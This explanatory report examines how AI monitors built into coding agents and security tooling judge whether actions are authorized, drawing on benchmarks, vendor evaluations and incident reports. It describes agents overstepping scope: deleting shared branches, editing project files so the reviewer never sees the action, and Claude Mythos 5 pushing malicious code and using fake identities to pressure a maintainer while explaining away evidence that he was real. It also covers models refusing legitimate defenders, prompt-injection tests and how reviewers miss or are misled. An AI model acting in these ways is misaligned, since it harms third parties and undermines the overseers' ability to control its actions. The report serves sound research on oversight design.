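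Missing limits account for most of the leniency, but not all of it. Codex's reviewer rates an action's authorization and its risk separately. With the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions in its set as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned something like reversibility or small scale, so the seemingly low stakes led it to approve actions it had rated as poorly authorized. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports a related problem in a guardrail that scores how much an action looks like an attack. On average, the score changed more when an authorized action took a value from a legitimate tool instead of directly from the user than when the action became unauthorized.

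One can read both groups of tests as showing that judges give more weight to how an action looks than to who allowed it. They are too strict when formal evidence clears an alarming action, and too lenient when a vague remark resembles consent to an ordinary one. This leniency is a common source of misses in coding agents.

Three tests built in different ways give fairly good support to the strict half of this reading. Support for the lenient half is weaker, because most of the misses in the coding tests came from the missing limits, not from how the judge weighed permission. None of these tests gave the same judge both alarming and ordinary actions, with a signed grant for each in some cases and a vague remark in others. For the payroll agent, such a test would pair both the payroll file and, say, the office lunch menu with a signed approval in one case and "sort out whatever the accountants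 need" in another. Without such a test, the differences between the existing tests could also come from their instructions or their choice of cases.

The direction of error also depends on the model. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios, each pairing one fixed action, such as a refund, with four sets of evidence. Two sets make the action lawful and two make it forbidden, for example because someone has withdrawn the delegation. Three security experts labeled the 200 cases and agreed unanimously on 186. Two of the eight judges got all 160 test cases right. They were Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, an OpenAI model built to apply written policies. A content-safety model from Nvidia allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. On a harder set of access requests, labeled by formal policy software, Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of 767 lawful requests,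 while the small model Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of 448 forbidden ones.

### Larger models, more reasoning and second opinions

In the Serdar and Mertayak test, giving judges more time to reason helped some and hurt others. GPT-5.4 nano's false-block rate fell from 80% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 14% to 30%. Gemini at its minimal setting had been the most accurate judge in the test. Larger models did not reliably do better either. At the low reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters had a false-block rate of 23%, compared with 41% for the 120-billion-parameter version. Single comparisons like these are weak evidence because each condition had only 56 authorized scenarios and there were no significance tests. The test also covers only models available by June 8, 2026.

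Stronger models also failed to fix the reviewers in coding agents. Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced each product's judge with a stronger model from the same company, without adding the missing limits. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the new model refused to give a verdict at the second stage of review, which the product treats as a block. Claude Code's false blocks on another set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

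A more capable model can help a great deal when the judge can see the whole policy. On the formal access requests, Qwen3.5-9B was right 69.4% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 99.1%, though only the larger model reasoned before answering. Adding a second judge is less promising. When Jing and colleagues required approval from both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, the added check eliminated the larger model's only wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests.

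Training on both needless refusals and unsafe compliance did better. *AgentBoundary* used examples of both to train a small model that rewrites an agent's reasoning just before it acts. Across ten configurations, agents completed 18.2 percentage points more of the alarming authorized tasks on average and avoided 5.4 points more of the disguised forbidden ones. GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled to 57.8%, while its score on the forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%. An untrained version raised completion to 46.7% but lowered the score on forbidden tasks to 87.6%. With the trained version, however, GPT-5.5's safety score over all four kinds of task fell by 3.9 points.

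## How do the reviewers built into coding agents read a user's permission?

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each come with a monitor that has to work out from ordinary conversation what the user has permitted. A developer types a request, the agent proposes a command, and a second AI model decides whether the command may run. The feature is called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Both companies introduced it because users were tired of constant approval requests.

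### Approval fatigue

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Users were approving 93% of these requests when Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, and 97% by August. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the work plans Claude submitted for approval, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because plans need more changes.

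People who tire of permission prompts often turn them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules, such as one allowing any command that starts Python, were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts disabled. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python."

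CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

The user usually knows what they meant to permit, something the monitor can't see. If the user approves a request without reading it, the monitor still doesn't learn what they meant, and asking may do more harm than good by the earlier rule for weighing whether to ask.

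### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to its reviewer. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, normally run without review. Most edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because developers usually keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes afterwards. A user's own rules can exempt other commands, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

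The reviewer is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err toward blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reads the same text again in the second stage and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

Under its instructions, the reviewer judges an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer judges the script. The reviewer compares the action with a list of block rules, which cover harms such as destroying data or weakening security, and then checks whether an exception applies. Finally, it considers whether the user authorized the action.

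The reviewers built into coding agents have strict instructions about permission. They are instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Similarly, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. A user who asks for a cleanup may mean only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server.

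By November 2026, Anthropic had spelled out these rules in more detail. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a force-push overwrites the history of a shared branch, so telling the agent that it may force-push does not clear the block unless the user also names the branch. The approval then covers one action, unless the user made it a standing approval.

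The reviewer applies a user's prohibitions more broadly than approvals. Once a user has said "don't push," the reviewer blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the ban by deciding that it has met the user's conditions. The reviewer finds the ban by rereading the conversation at every check, not from a stored rule, so the ban is lost if compaction removes the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any ban that must hold.

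According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a listed exception or a user's explicit instruction can override the softer blocks, but hard blocks always apply. The built-in hard block is against data exfiltration, which means sending private data to an outside party. If the reviewer classified the payroll email as exfiltration, the finance director couldn't override the block by typing an approval. Someone would have to leave auto mode or send the file by hand.

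The company could instead list the accounting firm as a trusted destination. But that entry would apply to every email sent there, so it would count in favor of the unapproved payroll email as much as the approved one.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without evading the decision. It usually finds one, so a false block often means only a retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, a run with no user present ended at that point, but in the November version the agent keeps working without running the blocked action. This prevents a few false blocks from ending a long job, but it also gives an unattended agent more chances to propose an action that the reviewer wrongly allows.

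### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results, because either could mislead the reviewer. A separate program scans the tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like prompt injection.

The reviewer did worse on a set of real overreaching actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. When given only the tool calls, the reviewer had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This makes sense, because without the user's messages it has almost no evidence of what the user permitted. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

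An outside test suggests that Claude Code's auto mode relies heavily on the user's messages when it reviews an action. For *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defenses for AI agents, researchers needed Claude Code's agent to propose particular tool calls. When they put the instruction to make those calls in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call. To get verdicts on the calls themselves, they had to move the instruction to the system prompt, where developers configure a model.

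The restricted view also hides where a detail came from. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel an old job, and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. The reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that ID by looking up the user's jobs or made it up, because it doesn't receive the result of the lookup. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for protection against prompt injection.

Yang and colleagues had nine models review recorded actions under a common procedure modeled on Qwen Code's reviewer. When the request stated exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations if they saw no tool results, compared with 4% if they did.

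Tool results didn't help when the request left out the limits. The miss rate across all tasks was 58% without the results and 62% with them. A reviewer that learns a job belongs to someone else still has to know whether the user may cancel other people's jobs. The tests planted no instructions in the reviewer's input, so they show the benefit of tool results but not the added risk of prompt injection.

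### The March results

Anthropic tested the system on ordinary tool calls by its own employees, on real cases of overreach, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

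The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can remove false blocks but can't catch anything the first stage let through. It cleared about 95% of the flagged ordinary calls, but it also cleared about 11% of the flagged overreaching actions, so misses rose.

The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This makes the labels somewhat trustworthy, since a person who refuses an action usually knows what they wanted. But the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may do better or worse on it.

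Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the reviewer had correctly identified the danger of deleting something or overwriting history but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR," meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new action.

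The reviewer's misses usually came from reading a real permission too broadly. Judges in SteerBench-Work showed a different weakness, often rejecting formal evidence that cleared an alarming action. In coding sessions, the evidence is usually a casual remark that could plausibly mean several things. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix the problem, but every change did more harm than good.

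### When one agent gives orders to another

A coding agent can pass part of a job to a sub-agent, which works in its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. A reviewer that looked only at this conversation would mistake the instruction for the user's permission.

Suppose a payroll clerk asks the main agent to prepare a summary of last month's salaries. The main agent decides that the accounting firm should have the figures too, and tells a sub-agent to email it the payroll file. In the sub-agent's conversation, this looks like a clear instruction that names the file and the recipient. It meets the strict rule for interpreting permission, although the clerk never mentioned the accounting firm.

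Anthropic therefore runs the reviewer at the handoff, before the sub-agent starts, when it can still compare the order with the user's request and block the delegation. If the reviewer wrongly lets the order through, later checks are less likely to catch the mistake, because the order then looks like permission from the user.

The reviewer checks each of the sub-agent's actions, then examines the full record once the sub-agent finishes, in case a prompt injection took over partway through. If the reviewer finds a problem at that point, the only consequence is a warning attached to the results. The warning can stop the main agent from relying on those results, but it can't recall an email the sub-agent has already sent. By November, Anthropic had extended the review to messages that agents send each other while they work.

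### Codex reviews only at the boundary

OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, handles only requests to act outside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files Codex's commands can change and whether they can use the network. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. For anything else, Codex has to ask, and when Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent answers in place of the user.

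OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. This access may let it tell who owns a job, but can also expose it to instructions planted in tool results.

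OpenAI (2026) describes a reviewer that can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization. The reviewer has also approved some medium-risk actions that it rated as poorly authorized, as the previous section described.

After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten in its last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal by selecting the blocked action from a list. This approval covers only that action and allows one retry. The reviewer sees the approval but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users authorize such an action. Selecting an action from the list is much closer to a proper grant of permission than a remark in conversation, because the user approves a specific action after seeing it.

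Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how the system works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues compared its decisions with approvals users had already given, so this figure mainly shows how often the reviewer would have spared people an interruption. The figure doesn't show that the actions were authorized, because users sometimes approve actions without understanding them. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.

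Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a security guarantee. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also isn't meant to catch a model hiding its intentions, since such a model could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### Why the two companies' figures don't compare

Auto mode missed 17% of overreaching actions, and Auto-review missed 9.7%. These figures don't show that Codex has the better reviewer.

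| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than lookups and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Sees tool results | No | Yes |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Misses | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

*Figures from March 2026 for auto mode and April 2026 for Auto-review.*

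For unauthorized actions, Anthropic used real mistakes that its employees had noticed, and OpenAI generated its cases. Auto mode missed only 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic data leaks, a third of its miss rate on the real mistakes.

The refusal rates also have different denominators. OpenAI's 0.9% covers only actions that the sandbox had already held back. The seven refusals in the illustration are 0.07% of all 10,000 actions. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the refusals were mistakes, whereas Anthropic counts its 0.4% as false blocks.

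When Yang and colleagues gave both products the same tasks, the order reversed. Claude Code's reviewer let through 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. Codex's reviewer let through 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions and blocked 12 of 116 authorized ones. But these figures are not directly comparable, because each reviewer judged only the actions its own agent proposed. Codex's agent proposed more than three times as many out-of-scope actions as Claude Code's, and they may have been harder to recognize.

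### An outside test with vague permissions

Yang and colleagues took their tasks from AmPermBench, which Ji and colleagues built in spring 2026 to test auto mode. It has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some name the exact target, while others only hint that some old items "could use attention." The requests also vary in how many objects they might cover and whether the systems are low-impact or in production. For each request, an answer key lists the objects the agent may change. The forbidden objects are closely related to the permitted ones, such as a colleague's job with a nearly identical name.

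The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were out of scope according to the answer key. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 (81%) through.

The reviewer never saw 51 of the 115. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored objects in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it edited these files instead, which had the same effect. Auto mode lets such edits through without review, on the grounds that a developer can check them later. That reasoning works for program code but less well when editing a file cancels someone's job. In November, Anthropic still exempted edits inside the project folder from review, apart from a list of protected locations.

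The other 64 misses were the reviewer's own, out of the 91 out-of-scope actions it examined. Its decisions depended more on the stakes than on whether the user had authorized the action. When the task moved from a low-impact system to a production system, misses across all actions fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode blocked more actions on production systems but was no better at telling authorized actions from out-of-scope ones, and it stopped a larger share of the authorized ones.

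The agent finished 29.7% of the tasks correctly without touching anything forbidden when auto mode was off, and 32.8% when it was on. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the reviewer stopped some unauthorized restarts in production.

This was a stress test, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing its results directly with Anthropic's 17%. It used simulated systems and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another Claude model labeled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 sampled labels. The reviewer also often had no way to know the rule it was supposed to enforce, because of the missing limits described in the previous section. That would be a flaw in a study of how well a model reasons, but in a study of hidden permission it is close to the real situation, in which the user knows the limit and doesn't think to mention it.

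Vague requests carry most of the risk. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks, neither Claude Code's agent nor Codex's proposed anything out of scope on the 32 requests that named their target. When requests covered a range of ticket numbers instead, 38% of those to Claude Code and 63% of those to Codex led to an out-of-scope proposal. So a developer who usually names the branch or the job will see far fewer misses than the benchmark suggests.

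### People compared with auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscribers, and published evidence that it was safer than asking people for permission. In the main experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

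Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Adding the testers' judgment to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

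This is good evidence that people click through permission requests. It is weaker evidence about how well they judge whether an action was authorized, because the commands were obviously dangerous and the published results include no authorized versions of them. A reviewer that blocked every alarming command would have scored at least as well. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. A developer whose database is at risk may read more carefully, and will often know whether they asked for the action.

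Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

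This comparison takes permission into account and comes from real work. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks and habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flag sessions for attempts that auto mode then blocks, the auto mode group will contain more harmless sessions, and its rate of serious harm will look lower.

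Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this work and wanted to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The tester study is still hard to dismiss because it was blinded and reported exact counts, and a gap of 800 to six is too large to come from small choices in the setup. The choice of question matters more, because the same reviewer can do well on one test and poorly on another. Anthropic compared auto mode with inattentive people facing alarming commands, and auto mode did much better. The outside researchers gave it ordinary commands with unclear limits, and it let most of the unauthorized ones through.

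In another commissioned test, the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review was 5.83%. But when Anthropic's latest models ran with no reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average, so we can learn little from the auto mode result about how much protection auto mode adds. Willison hoped the finding was right but wanted more independent confirmation.

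Anthropic presents auto mode as a substitute only for careless review, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Facts that the software now looks up

Some of the later improvements came from giving the reviewer more context. In a two-week project, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

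One of the added facts is whether there is unsaved work. Claude Code itself checks for this before the agent runs a command that could discard changes, and passes the result to the reviewer. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to trust the agent's account or read what the agent has read.

Another is whether a code repository is public. Pushing company code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one can be a leak. In August, Anthropic said that the reviewer now checks where the code is going. However, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, the reviewer treats a repository as private unless its address or something in the conversation indicates otherwise. If the agent looks up whether the repository is public, the result may not reach the reviewer, because it arrives as tool output. The user can supply this information by writing that the repository is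 public. Until then, the reviewer may let the agent push confidential code to it.

The companies' error rates from the spring are for older reviewers. By November, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode by default on every plan, and auto mode's default reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than the one used for the March figures. Codex's reviewer changed from GPT-5.4 in April to GPT-5.6 Luna in the version that Yang and colleagues tested.

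Anthropic also lets organizations attach their own notes to a tool's result, and the reviewer treats these notes as information from the application. A company could use such a note to show the reviewer the finance director's approval in the ticketing system. The reviewer would still have to judge whether that approval covers this payroll file and this recipient.

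## How can anyone tell an authorized security test from an attack?

In a penetration test, an organization has people try to break into its computer systems so it can fix the weaknesses they find. The testers look for flaws, guess passwords and run many of the same programs that criminals run. Unlike criminals, they have the owner's permission, but a log of their commands can look exactly like a log of a real break-in.

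Permission is harder to check for a security test than for the payroll email. The finance director works for the company whose agent sends the email, so the company's monitor can at least check with the director. When a tester asks an AI model for help attacking a system, the system's owner may be another organization that takes no part in the conversation. The tester may have a signed contract, a verbal agreement or no permission, and the model's only evidence is what the tester says.

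Ordinary defensive work raises a milder version of the same problem, because someone who asks how malware survives a restart may want to remove it or to copy it.

### Refusing legitimate defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The organizers had approved all the activity, so every refusal counts as a false block. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%.

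Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload," compared with 11.2% of the rest. Mentioning authorization didn't help. When students said that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. The models refused 50% of requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a mention of authorization.

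Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when a request already sounded dangerous, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the mention and keep the technical content. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the mention itself increases refusals, although the rewriting may have changed other things. In one published example, the rewritten request still said the work was for a cybersecurity challenge, and the model that had refused the original helped.

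These rates are based on small counts. The published percentages imply only about 30 refusals among the requests that mentioned authorization, and the 50% rate seems to come from about ten requests.

The researchers also counted refusals with software that searched for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for." A helpful answer about malware might contain either phrase. In a sample of 200 responses, the software counted 50% as refusals, while human raters counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds. But the software may also have overcounted more for some subjects than others, which would exaggerate differences such as the one between malware analysis (34.3% refused) and questions about reading logs (none refused).

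All three models date from 2024. Newer ones probably still make this kind of mistake, judging by the AgentBoundary results on alarming but authorized tasks.

### What a claim of authorization is worth

Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning authorization may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. Attackers have often posed as authorized testers or security researchers to get help from AI models. The competition data includes no attackers, so it doesn't show how many attackers the same caution would have stopped.

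Treating a claim of authorization as a warning sign may even be reasonable. Only about 6% of the students' requests mentioned authorization. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests come from attackers, and that 30% of the attackers claim to be authorized, compared with 6% of the defenders. Then 30 attackers and 54 defenders make the claim, so a request that includes it has a 36% chance of coming from an attacker, up from 10% for requests overall.

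Campbell and colleagues want models to reason better about users' intent. That should help when the rest of the conversation makes the purpose clear, for example when a student pastes in the logs of an attack in progress. It can't make a user's claim to have permission more reliable, because a liar can type the same sentence as an honest tester.

### Checking who is asking

OpenAI and Anthropic now place fewer restrictions on security work by people whose identity they have checked. OpenAI's program is called Trusted Access for Cyber. TechRound quotes OpenAI's reasoning that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the access they have. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals have to pass a government ID check and the kind of identity checks that banks run on new customers. Since September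 1, 2026, they also have to sign in with a passkey tied to a physical device, which makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account. Members who don't do this return to standard access.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of the work it covers | Who can join | What applicants provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Individuals and organizations | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of their work |
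| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing attack tools | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of expertise, such as an industry accreditation |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids or interbank transfer systems | Organizations, up to 25 users | Also evidence that they are authorized to test systems of this type |

Membership covers only two kinds of work: securing an organization's own systems, and independent research such as looking for flaws under a company's public reward program. A firm that wants to use the models on its customers' systems needs separate approval for each service it offers. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse afterwards.

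These checks make it much harder to falsely claim authorization. A criminal would have to obtain a convincing identity or business record, and a member who misuses the models has already given a name. But the checks also turn away some honest people. A small testing firm without a recognized credential needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, so two experts who started a firm last month don't qualify for Red Team Access. Anthropic also said in an October version of its rules that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Honest applicants who are turned away are wrongly blocked when they apply instead of during a conversation.

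### A verified person is not a verified target

An identity check establishes who is asking for help, but not who owns the system they want to attack. Suppose a respected testing firm has Red Team Access and approval for client work. An employee with a grudge could point the model at a former employer, abusing a genuine job as Skelton did at Morrisons. An honest colleague could mistype the target's address. Or the client could request a test of a server it rents, without realizing that it needs the hosting company's consent. The firm's credentials would look the same in all three cases as in an authorized test.

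Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The promise is useful, but teams make it when they apply, before most of the tests exist. The published requirements don't ask applicants to name each target or supply its owner's consent. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, and for client work it describes how its service runs and what customers receive. When one of its testers later enters an address, the model still has no way to check whether the client owns it. A signed statement of scope that lists the systems could provide one.

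Testers can also get the target wrong when nobody is lying. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left it connected. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's first report, quoted in Willison (2026), Claude attacked one company because the company's name happened to match the fictional name in the test.

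A monitor that read these instructions would have found apparent permission from people entitled to run the test. But those people had no authority over a stranger's systems, and they were wrong about which systems the model could reach. To recognize the attack as unauthorized, the monitor would have needed to know that the address was outside the simulation.

Such cases seem to be rare in Anthropic's records. After finding the fourth one, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no others as serious.

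### Testing a company's own agents

A company that owns the systems, runs the test and operates the monitor doesn't need outside consent, but its authorized tests can still set off alarms. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief Australia reports that over five months the monitor examined tens of millions of records of the agents' work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these came from deliberate internal red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behavior. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

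The alerts about red-teaming are not quite mistakes, because the monitor probably recognized the behavior correctly but couldn't tell that someone had arranged it. OpenAI could label its tests so that the monitor ignores them, but then the tests would no longer show whether the monitor catches real misbehavior. Anyone who wanted to avoid detection would also have a reason to misuse the label.

OpenAI instead sent the alerts to its safety oversight and security incident teams, whose members can find out whether a colleague was running a test. A thousand alerts in five months is about 200 a month, which a few people can handle. The arrangement also works because the monitor looked at conversations afterwards, so a needless alert took some staff time but didn't stop anyone's work. If OpenAI starts blocking actions before they run, as it hopes to, the same alerts will interrupt the tests.

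It is hard to judge from these figures how well the monitor finds real misbehavior, because "many" could mean 300 of the alerts or 900. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged everything employees reported through internal channels, which is encouraging, although employees can report only what they notice.

### When a test leaves its target

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and AISI owned the systems they were supposed to attack. But in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

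Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

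Some agents targeted strangers using internet access that AISI had deliberately given them so that they could download tools. They didn't break out of their test environment. AISI had also switched off the model developers' filters for dangerous requests, which would have interfered with a test of attacking ability. A monitor that blocked everything resembling an attack would have interfered with the test too. A useful monitor would have had to allow attacks on the simulated network and block the same attacks elsewhere.

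No monitor was checking the runs for unsanctioned actions. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after those actions began. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. In some runs, it had also set the task up incorrectly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also went beyond that scope in some correctly configured runs.

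In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether a written limit would have stopped the attack. They used simulated tools to recreate the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and edited the summary of the agent's earlier work to add facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 trials.

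The explicit instruction therefore did far more to prevent attacks than facts from which the agent could have worked out the limit. Stating the limits similarly helped reviewers in the coding tests described earlier. Three in 25 is still a high rate of attacks on a person the agent has been told to leave alone. The rate might be lower if the limit appeared in the operator's original instructions, where it would normally be, instead of in a summary that also contained the agent's plan to attack.

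When the summary included about four of the added facts and Mythos 5 was asked directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still went ahead when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently did the same, though for some of them the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question. A monitor might therefore catch some attacks by asking a model the question separately. That wouldn't have been enough in the original incident, because without the added facts Mythos 5 usually didn't identify the problem even when asked.

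Instead, Mythos 5 tended to explain the evidence away. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. Human programmers who use coding assistants keep the same kind of file, so its presence was not evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, which supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from the reviewer in auto mode.

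### Gaps in the instructions

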